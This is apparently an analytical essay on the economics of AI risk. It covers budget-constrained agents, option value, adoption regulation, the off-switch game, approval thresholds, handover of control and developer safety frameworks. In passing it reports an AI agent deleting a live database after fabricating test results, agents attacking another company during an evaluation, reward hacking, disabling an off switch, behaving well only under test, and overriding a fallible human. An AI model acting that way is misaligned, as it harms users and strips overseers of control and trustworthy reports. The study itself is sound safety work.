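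The AI is meant to be risk-averse only about its own resources, and in their constitutions, Dhoot and colleagues told the models to follow users' preferences when handling users' money. Some of the caution still carried over to users' money in the Gemma models, so separating the two attitudes may be harder in training than in theory.

### When a tight budget backfires

An AI can also take too much or too little risk without having any special attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that simply adds up its rewards but has to stop when its budget runs out. The agent can't lose more than it has left, but its principal may have to bear the rest of the loss.

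In their example, the budget is a user's satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it falls to zero. The assistant can reply in three ways:

| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 |

The user does best with the moderate answer. But suppose satisfaction is down to 10 with one round left. The assistant can then lose only 10, so it values the moderate answer at 9 − 1 = 8 and the very detailed one at 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. It gives the very detailed answer and ignores most of the possible damage.

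In the last round, the assistant prefers the detailed answer whenever satisfaction is below 50, so cutting its budget from 60 to 40 would make it more reckless. Risk aversion helps only a little, because with the exponential function and a coefficient of 0.02 per point, the assistant would still give the detailed answer below about 39.

With many rounds left, a low budget instead makes the assistant cautious. It has a long future to lose, so it keeps asking for more detail to build up satisfaction slowly, even though this is worth little to the user. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' calculations, it stopped choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer, as the user would want. A principal that cuts the budget may therefore get more caution or less, depending on how far ahead the agent plans. The preference for quick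 rewards that Dhoot and colleagues found could make an agent more reckless, though nobody has tested this.

Heavier penalties don't fix the problem, because an assistant with only 10 to lose will act the same whether the penalty is −100 or −1,000,000. The principal could instead raise the reward for asking for more detail from 1 to above 9, which works because asking can never lead to the disastrous outcome. Where every action carries some chance of that outcome, no change in rewards is sure to prevent it.

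The model assumes a perfect planner that knows all the odds, so its thresholds won't carry over to real systems. But companies close to bankruptcy have a similar incentive to gamble when they have little left to lose. A principal that wants to limit an AI's resource use may do better to cap each action than to let the total budget run low. In the example, ruling out the very detailed answer removes the reckless option and leaves the assistant with as much to lose as before.

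## Waiting to learn before an irreversible step

In most of the models so far, the principal decides immediately. Waiting can be worthwhile if the principal expects to learn something and couldn't undo a mistake.

Suppose a company could use an AI system for two periods. The system yields 10 per period if it is harmless and causes an irreversible loss of 100 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 10%. Deploying it now is worth

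0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

If the company waits one period and learns whether the system is harmful, it will deploy the system only if it is harmless, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The company gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10.

If the company learns nothing by waiting, the danger in the second period is the same and there is half as much to gain. Deploying then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the company should deploy now. Waiting is better here only if the company learns a lot from it. If its tests catch only half of harmful systems, waiting is worth 4. They must catch more than 90% for waiting to beat immediate deployment, however many periods of use would follow.

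Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the idea in 1974 with the environment in mind. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should do more to prevent irreversible harm, as *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) reports. The result doesn't require risk aversion, and the company in the example has none.

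The company may have a third choice. Suppose a small trial yields 2 if the system is harmless, costs 5 if it is harmful and reveals the truth. It is worth

0.9 × (2 + 10) − 0.1 × 5 = 10.3

which beats both deploying and waiting. With these payoffs, the trial is best if the chance of harm is between about 8% and 29%. Below that range the company should deploy at once, and above it even the trial is too dangerous. However, the trial has to catch at least 77% of harmful systems to be better than immediate deployment. It could easily miss that mark if the harm appears only when millions of people use the system, or if a misaligned system recognises the trial and behaves well.

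The result also depends on the loss being irreversible. Suppose the harm is 50 in each period, and the company can switch the system off after the first one. Deploying now is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13, more than waiting or the trial. A company that can revise the system's autonomy during use therefore has less reason to wait.

### Adopting gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities. For example, AI that writes better also produces more effective disinformation.

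A planner who wants the highest expected value should let a sector switch once the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is one, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

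The planner learns by watching. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls and sectors with larger potential damage can switch. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because it also covers lesser disasters. A disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors that have switched get stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives the following shares of sectors using the new technology:

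| Years without a disaster | Chance of a disaster (μ) | New technology grows by 2.6% | New technology grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. A technology with faster growth takes longer to spread through the economy, because its potential damage also grows faster and, at a 4% discount rate, the distant future counts for so much that a delay of a few decades matters little. If the damage is smaller than the output the new technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

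This paradox is sensitive to the discount rate. If we raise the rate from 4% to 5%, the faster-growing technology reaches every sector in about 32 years instead of almost 60, while the slower one takes about 36. The case for gradual adoption is more robust than any particular timetable, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are. They also assume a risk-neutral planner, which matters a great deal when the disaster is human extinction, as in the work of Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom.

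### Why private adoption is too fast

A firm that bears only part of the damage has less reason to wait. In the two-period example, a company that bears a quarter of any loss values immediate deployment at 15.5 and the trial at about 10.7. So it deploys immediately, although society as a whole would get 8 from that choice and 10.3 from the trial.

The same thing happens in Acemoglu and Lensman's economy. In one of their illustrations, a firm bears the square root of the total damage. If its sector would suffer damage worth four times its output, the firm expects to bear only twice its output. Under their formula, the slower technology reaches every sector after about 31 years instead of 43, and the faster one after about 40 instead of 59.

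Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The platforms would then be among the first to adopt AI, even though a planner would want them among the last.

The remedy that works best in the model is a tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector at the expected damage the firm ignores:

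tax = μλη × (δ − γ)N/(ρ − g_N)

Here γ is the part of the damage that the firm bears, again as a multiple of output. For the firm that bears damage of twice its output, out of a total of four times, the tax on the slower technology starts at about 71% of output and falls to about 12% after 40 years without a disaster. A regulator is unlikely to know enough to set hundreds of such rates. A single rate for all sectors slows adoption but can't correct the order in which firms adopt, because those that would lose the least themselves still adopt first.

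Acemoglu and Lensman consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, which lets sectors with low potential damage adopt a new technology freely and bars the others from using it until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation when firms bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a single tax works better still. The regulator only has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous. They compare the sandbox with the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

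They set aside taxes levied after a disaster because these may not be credible. By then, every firm that can switch back has done so, and taxing the rest changes nothing. Gans, however, finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability for harm often does better than restrictions imposed beforehand. Liability could close the gap between γ and δ, but only up to the amount the firm can pay, so it seems better suited to moderate harms than to disasters.

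### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this assumption "lab learning" and shows how much the model's conclusions depend on it.

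His planner chooses in each of two periods how much of the economy should use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy using it. Suppose AI at full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, but also causes damage of 40 per period if it is harmful. Without learning, the planner adopts it fully if the chance of harm is below 25% and not at all otherwise. The table shows how much an optimist, who puts the chance at 20%, and a pessimist, who puts it at 26%, should adopt in the first period if laboratory tests catch half of all harmful systems and there is no discounting.

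| How the planner learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 67% | 47% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come straight from the model's payoffs, which some of the formulas printed in the 2024 draft don't match.)

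If the planner can reverse its decision and learns only through use, even the pessimist should adopt AI everywhere. The expected loss in the first period is 0.4, but the planner learns the truth and has a 74% chance of gaining 10 in the second. If the planner can't reverse its decision, adopting everywhere would lock in any harm, so both planners choose an intermediate level of adoption. The optimist holds back, and the pessimist adopts more than it would without learning. Irreversibility makes the planner wait altogether only when learning happens in the laboratory, as in the first version of the two-period example.

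The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in use as in testing, as many drugs and building materials do, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of the second kind. A school could test whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but finding out whether students stop making an effort would take years of real use.

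The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. If the first sign of harm is the disaster itself, the planner learns too late to act on it. This doesn't refute Gans, who is mostly concerned with harms on the scale of those from earlier information technology, but it limits what his argument implies for very capable systems. Laboratory tests can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

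The small trial in the first example is a compromise between the two positions. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments rather than a pause in development, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that early use might help society learn, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

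Regulators can also prepare to act on what they learn. Gans suggests funding research into several AI designs. Otherwise, by the time a harm is discovered, the industry may have advanced so far with one design that it has nothing safer to switch to. His precedent is nuclear power, where early military priorities favoured some reactor designs over others that might have been safer. Investment in limiting damage, such as tools against misinformation, can partly replace learning, because discovering a harm early is less valuable when it would do less damage.

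Rules can be hard to reverse too. *Radical Optionality* points out that a government may lock in badly designed rules by acting too early, or lose the ability to govern the technology by acting too late. The paper therefore recommends building the capacity to regulate now, whatever one expects from AI. Like the trial, this means giving up a little now to keep a good choice available later.

### Why more risk aversion can mean less waiting

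Risk aversion usually favours waiting when the alternative is a gamble. With the exponential utility function used earlier and a = 0.02, the certainty equivalent of immediate deployment in the two-period example falls from 8 to about −15, while that of waiting falls only from 9 to 8.9. This comparison does not show how the prospect of learning should change what a risk-averse principal does now.

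Gollier and colleagues study a product that people can use in two periods and whose harm depends on total use. Better information will arrive before the second period. Society therefore has a reason to use more now, because it can cut back later if the news is bad. But it also has a reason to use less now. Good news will lead to heavier use later, which means more exposure to whatever risk remains, and a prudent person saves more when the future is riskier.

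Which reason is stronger depends on the utility function u. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, and prudence, which measures how strongly risk makes someone save, is −u‴/u″. For the functions the paper studies in detail, expecting better information should reduce use now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If u(x) = x^(1−k)/(1−k), risk aversion is k/x and prudence is (k + 1)/x, so the condition becomes k < 1.

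An example shows why a higher k reverses the answer. Suppose early use draws on a reserve that the principal will need later. In the second period, the principal can stake any part of what is left on a technology that is equally likely to gain or lose the amount staked. It stakes nothing without information, but if it has a report that is right 80% of the time, it stakes some of the reserve on whichever outcome the report predicts.

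| Utility function | Share of the reserve staked | Change in the value of one more unit of reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (k = 0.5) | 88% | +17% |
| Logarithm (k = 1) | 60% | None |
| k = 2 | 33% | −10% |

A later report with better information would let the principal put its reserve to better use, which is a reason to save more now, but it would also make the principal better off on average, which is a reason to save less. The reason to save more is stronger for a bold principal, and the reason to save less is stronger for a cautious one. A cautious principal that expects better information should therefore use more of its reserve now.

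With exponential utility, prudence always equals risk aversion, so the condition fails at every level of risk aversion. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concludes that, because of effects like these, the simple option-value argument for precaution has a weak economic basis. The argument still holds when the choice is all or nothing and the loss is permanent, as in the two-period example. It is less reliable when a principal decides how much of a technology to use each year.

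### What market prices miss

Firms that invest in AI capacity also create risks for one another that no single firm can avoid by waiting. In Pinter's model, discussed earlier, market prices give AI agents some reason not to divert capacity from useful work, but they don't lead owners to install the amount of capacity best for society.

An owner takes account of how its own agents will behave and of how much it would lose in an accident that hits all firms. But it takes wages and the probability of the accident as given, although all the owners together determine both. This leaves out three costs of adding capacity:

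- When every firm expands, wages rise. Useful work then earns less, and agents divert more.
- More diversion makes the shared accident likelier, which encourages still more diversion.
- Everyone faces a greater chance of losing income in the accident.

The cost to society comes from the extra diversion, not from higher wages, which only move income from owners to workers. In Pinter's one-sector example, the market installs a capacity of 1, where one more unit costs 0.200 but benefits society by only 0.141. The best capacity is about 0.86, so the market overshoots by about a sixth, though this size is specific to the example.

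If owners must hire workers before the agents decide how to use the capacity, the first cost disappears from the comparison. An owner then sees that hiring more workers makes useful work more valuable to its agents. The other two costs remain because no owner controls the shared risk.

A charge on capacity, the obvious remedy, can backfire in an economy with two sectors. In one example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the first sector and 0.25% in the second. A small charge on the first sector makes people better off, but the same charge on the second makes them worse off, because expanding the second sector draws agents in the first back to useful work. A common charge of 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity helps slightly overall, with a gain equivalent to a 0.047% rise in consumption. Pinter's result agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman's that a uniform rule can be a poor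 substitute for one that distinguishes between sectors.

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well without doing the work. They don't necessarily buy too little of it, because if all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which undoes some of the reduction in diversion. It does help if all firms move a little of their spending from capacity to verification. Useful output then stays about the same at first, agents divert less and the shared accident becomes less likely.

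In a version of the model that runs over many periods, an accident makes the economy safer for a while. After a loss of 20% of income, firms can afford less new capacity, so useful AI work becomes scarcer and agents divert less. The chance of another accident falls from 4.9% to 3.0%, then climbs back as firms rebuild, because nobody in the model learns from the accident.

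## When to let the AI act and when to check

A firm that uses an AI system can still have someone check an action before the AI takes it. Checking takes time, and the checker can be wrong too, so the firm has to decide which actions are worth checking.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human who can switch off an AI. The AI is uncertain how much a possible action is worth to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

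Suppose the action is a software change that is worth 10 with 80% probability and −30 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If an engineer who always judges correctly can veto the change, it goes ahead only if it is good, and the average value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The veto adds 6, which is the expected loss it prevents.

An engineer who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time still raises the value to

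0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6.6

so the firm should pay up to 4.6 for the check. The check adds something until the engineer is wrong about 43% of the time. But someone who approves half of all changes at random halves the value from 2 to 1. The veto is useful only if the decision depends on what the change is worth, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish an off switch from a lightning strike.

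People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models an imperfect human who approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 10, she approves 73% of the good changes and only 5% of the bad ones, for a value of 5.6.

The paper's main question is whether the AI would leave the switch alone. An AI that wants only what the firm wants, but isn't sure what that is, also gains 6 from the veto, so it has a reason to keep it. If the AI is certain that its action is good and thinks the human might err, it has a reason to disable the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

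Making the AI as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the AI had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the AI can learn only from the human. If it could learn in another way, it might disable the off switch, find out what the action is worth and decide for itself.

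A larger limitation is that the AI in the game has no aims of its own. A veto that is worth 6 to the firm may be worth nothing to a misaligned AI, so the firm can't rely on this incentive with the systems it has most reason to worry about.

### When the human is wrong

Now suppose the AI's changes are good 98% of the time and the engineer still errs 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.2 and checking about 8.8, because the engineer blocks many more good changes than bad ones. A change she vetoes is still 84% likely to be good. An AI that shared the firm's aims would do better to override her here, and whenever its changes are good more than about 96% of the time.

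In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an AI that uses a human's orders to infer what she wants. They define its autonomy advantage as the extra value, on average, of acting on its own estimate instead of following the order. They prove that an ideal AI never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. The advantage is eventually larger with a more erratic human, but it takes longer to appear because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

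This proof assumes that the AI has the right model of the human. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the AI disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the AI more obedient, but it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

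The software example supports this advice. If the AI estimates that 98% of its changes are good but only 80% are, overriding the engineer reduces the value from 6.6 to 2. If the AI's estimate is correct, obeying her reduces the value by only 0.44. If these are the only two possibilities, the firm should keep the veto binding unless it is more than 91% sure that the AI's estimate is correct.

### An approval threshold

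Let p be the chance that the AI is right, L the loss from a bad action and k the cost of a perfect check. Good actions go ahead with or without the check, so their benefit makes no difference to the choice. The check prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and the AI should act alone only if this is no more than k:

p ≥ 1 − k/L

The required reliability rises quickly with the possible loss. The last column of this table shows how many trials in a row the AI would have to pass to demonstrate that reliability with 95% confidence, if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

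| Loss from a bad action (k = 1) | Required chance of being right | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 100 | 99% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | about 30,000 |

Few firms could run 30,000 realistic trials of a dangerous action, so they will have to keep checking such actions even if the AI has a perfect record.

Real checks are imperfect. If the reviewer catches a share d of bad actions and wrongly blocks a share f of good ones, each worth G, the threshold becomes

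p ≥ (dL − k)/(dL + fG)

With L = 10,000, G = 10, d = 50% and f = 10%, the threshold falls from 99.99% to 99.96% because the check is worth less, even though the action is no safer. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the firm loses 90 on average if it lets the AI act alone and 42 if it checks first, so it should forbid the action.

The burden and quality of checks also depend on how much one person has to check. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a manager's span of control and ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. An engineer who has time to check only ten of the day's hundred changes should choose the ten with the largest expected losses, (1 − p)L. The main drawback of checking one change is then the loss she could have prevented by checking another.

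In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) describe a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an AI may take without asking. In the version that allows for risk, an action is inside the envelope if

P(the action meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R)

The threshold α never falls as the severity of the action, R, rises. The conditions are that the AI has understood the task, relies on permitted evidence, uses a permitted method and has the authority to act. Armesto and Kolb give no formula for α, but 1 − k/L would be a natural choice, with L as the severity. The threshold is harder to meet because all four conditions must hold. If each holds independently with 99% probability, all four hold only 96% of the time, which is enough for a loss of 10 but not for a loss of 100.

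Their example is an AI that rebooks business travel. It may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it has to ask about larger increases and can't change an international trip without approval. They also point out that an AI may be allowed to take some steps separately but not together, such as drafting a payment and then approving it.

Approval thresholds need a similar rule. An AI that is right 95% of the time could make 100 payments without a check if each error would affect only one payment and lose 10. But if one misunderstanding would make all 100 wrong, the firm risks losing 1,000 and should check the batch unless the AI is at least 99.9% reliable. Armesto and Kolb's framework is conceptual, and they report no data on whether such envelopes work.

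### Judging the AI by work that people have corrected

A firm needs an estimate of p, and the obvious source is the AI's past work. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) shows that checking can make the AI look more reliable than it is. Suppose an AI gets two thirds of its outputs right and a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors, so that 90% of the delivered work is correct. If the firm judges the AI by the delivered work, the AI seems reliable enough to act alone when k = 1 and L = 10, but only two thirds of its outputs would be right without the reviewer. Azevedo calls this masking and proposes granting authority based on the AI's uncorrected work.

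He also calculates how much review a quality target requires. If the AI gets 55% of its outputs right and reviewers correct 65% of the errors they see, they have to review at least 85% of the outputs to get 80% correct. Reviewing everything would get only 84% correct, so these reviewers could not reach a 90% target.

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however much they review. If they catch a smaller share as they tire, they would need to review more than 85%, or might never reach the target. The AI's measured record also depends on how the firm treats old evidence. In one of Azevedo's examples, an AI that is right 80% of the time scores 67% because old results lose weight and the score drifts towards zero without new ones. If the score drifted towards 50% instead, it would be 75%.

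The central rule of the theory is less convincing. Azevedo minimises a burden of oversight that rises with the square of the amount of work delegated, while requiring the AI to deliver enough correct work. The solution delegates work on each type of task in proportion to

σ√(σ(1 − σ))

where σ is the AI's success rate. This peaks at a success rate of 75%. Unless a separate limit intervenes, tasks that the AI gets right 99% of the time receive less than a third as much delegated work as tasks it gets right 75% of the time. They even receive less than tasks it gets right half the time.

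This conflicts with the approval threshold, which gives a more reliable AI more freedom. The odd result arises because the oversight burden includes a factor of 1/√(σ(1 − σ)), which raises the burden as the success rate σ approaches 100%. The factor comes from Fisher information, a measure of how easily data can distinguish one success rate from another. Azevedo doesn't show that it also measures the burden of oversight. The formula would make more sense as a guide to where review is most useful, but even then it doesn't account for how much damage an error would do.

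### Taking back control when errors cluster

The chance of an error can also change while the AI is working. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, having already fabricated data and test results. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, cite the case as a reason to treat earlier errors as warnings. They model errors with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

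rate at time t = μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …

μ is the normal rate, t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past incidents, and φ is the extra risk from an incident, which fades with time.

Suppose an agent normally has 0.05 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.4 to that rate, half of which fades every hour. An incident costs 10, and a human who prevents all incidents costs 2 an hour. If switching were free, the human should be in charge whenever the rate is above 0.2. The rate reaches 0.45 after one incident and 0.65 if a second follows an hour later. It then takes two hours to fall back to 0.2, and taking over for those two hours saves about 3.5. Taking over after the first incident would have saved only about 1.5. If it costs 2 to hand control over and back, the firm should wait for the second incident. These savings leave out any further incidents the agent might have set off, which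 strengthen the case for taking over. A company that pauses an AI system after an accident and later restores access faces a similar choice.

Yan and colleagues looked for clustering in two sets of records. One set, AgentLogs, contains the work of coding agents on the software site GitHub. They used 163 sessions from five projects, fitted the Hawkes model to 85 of them and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. It predicted the timing and type of the incidents better than a model in which past incidents don't affect the chance of new ones. The gain was 15.3 units of log likelihood, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 25.2. That is equivalent to a likelihood about a third higher per incident.

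ODCV-Bench contains 950 test runs in which agents carried out tasks with conflicting goals. Past failures helped predict later ones here too, with a gain of 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0). But most of the 270 failures were technical slips, such as leaving out a required argument or calling a tool that doesn't exist, so we can learn little from them about deliberate misbehaviour.

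The evidence for clustering is still thin. Only 23 of the 52 AgentLogs incidents in the test followed an earlier one in the same session. With an earlier, smaller test set, the 95% interval for the gain included zero, and Yan and colleagues describe both analyses as exploratory. They also acknowledge that errors can cluster because some tasks are harder than others. The cause affects when to hand control back, because the risk fades with time if one error causes the next, but lasts until the hard part is finished if the task is hard.

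They then trained a policy in a simulation to decide how much to check and when to switch between human and AI control. Its score combined project quality with penalties for supervision, risk and handovers. Starting with the AI in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. Starting with a human, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. Without the record of when incidents happened, the same learning method scored −97.2 from a human start, worse than permanent human control. However, that record didn't improve the results of two other learning methods.

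The best amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. When the AI started in charge, the human had control 46% of the time in the standard case. This share fell to 1% when incidents affected later risk half as much, and rose to 74% when they affected it one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard case to 25% above it cut the human's share from 76% to 14% and raised the average number of incidents from 5.1 to 6.2.

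A firm would therefore need good estimates of both before using such a policy, and nobody has yet tested it on a real system. The simulation assumes that checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another and that the human notices incidents immediately, but the two sets of records don't test either assumption. The policy controls only how soon a handover is likely, so a firm would still need a separate emergency stop.

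### How long a task the AI can do alone

A firm could also check at fixed points, such as after each hour's worth of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced a measure that is relevant to how far apart the checks can be. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. Its 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

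The length of task an AI can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Aigazine reported that the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Even the lower bound is almost six times the 80% estimate.

Under the approval threshold, a 50% success rate is enough only if a failure is no worse than two checks, and 80% only if it is no worse than five. If a failure is as bad as ten checks, the AI has to succeed at least 90% of the time. If success depends on the logarithm of task length, extending the curve through METR's two estimates gives a 90% horizon of about 14 minutes. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about nine seconds, but extending it that far is unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time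 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March 2026, after publishing its figures for Claude Opus 4.6, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least informative for the most capable systems.

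A time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people, not how long the AI can safely run unattended. METR notes that AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an hour-long task may take an agent only minutes. The test tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents do substantially worse when the scoring considers the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Success rates also don't measure harm, since a failed task may only waste time and an agent can complete a task while causing damage that the scoring doesn't count.

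An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell these groups apart in advance could let the AI do the first group unchecked and give the second to people.

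## How developers and governments set limits in practice

AI developers have to decide how much freedom to give a model as a whole, as well as whether to allow single actions. Several have published safety frameworks that set out when they will train, use or release a model. Some of the rules restrict a model once it reaches a fixed level of capability, while under others the company weighs benefits against risks.

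### Anthropic's changed position on pausing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the duty to pause. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Such models either could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI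 progress that is plausibly due to automation.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable.

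Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Weighing benefits against risks in this way resembles the expected-utility rule, although the policy doesn't set a degree of risk aversion. The company may also argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

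A company that weighs the risk it adds should count only the benefits it adds. Suppose AI brings society a benefit of 100, rivals would deliver 90 of that without the company, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 2,000. If the company's participation raises the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 5%, it adds a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 20, so the company should stop. But if it compares the loss of 20 with the full benefit of 100, it will carry on. Anthropic's policy requires an account of the benefits, "if any", of continuing, which should help readers spot this mistake.

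A fixed threshold would still leave a lot to judgement. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to a fixed rule. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model with "High" capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

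Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, no benefit is large enough to excuse inadequate safeguards. This resembles Peterson's rule, which rejects any option that could fall below a set minimum. However, the framework requires safeguards to reduce risk "sufficiently" without giving a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, complains that without a stated level of assurance the document isn't much of a commitment.

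The missing number matters because "sufficiently" small could mean very different limits, depending on how risk-averse society is. If a release would bring society $10 billion if all goes well and cost it $200 billion if it leads to severe harm, a risk-neutral society should accept a chance of harm of up to 4.8%. With the exponential utility function used earlier and a = 0.02 per billion dollars, it should accept no more than about 0.34%.

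OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it has to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

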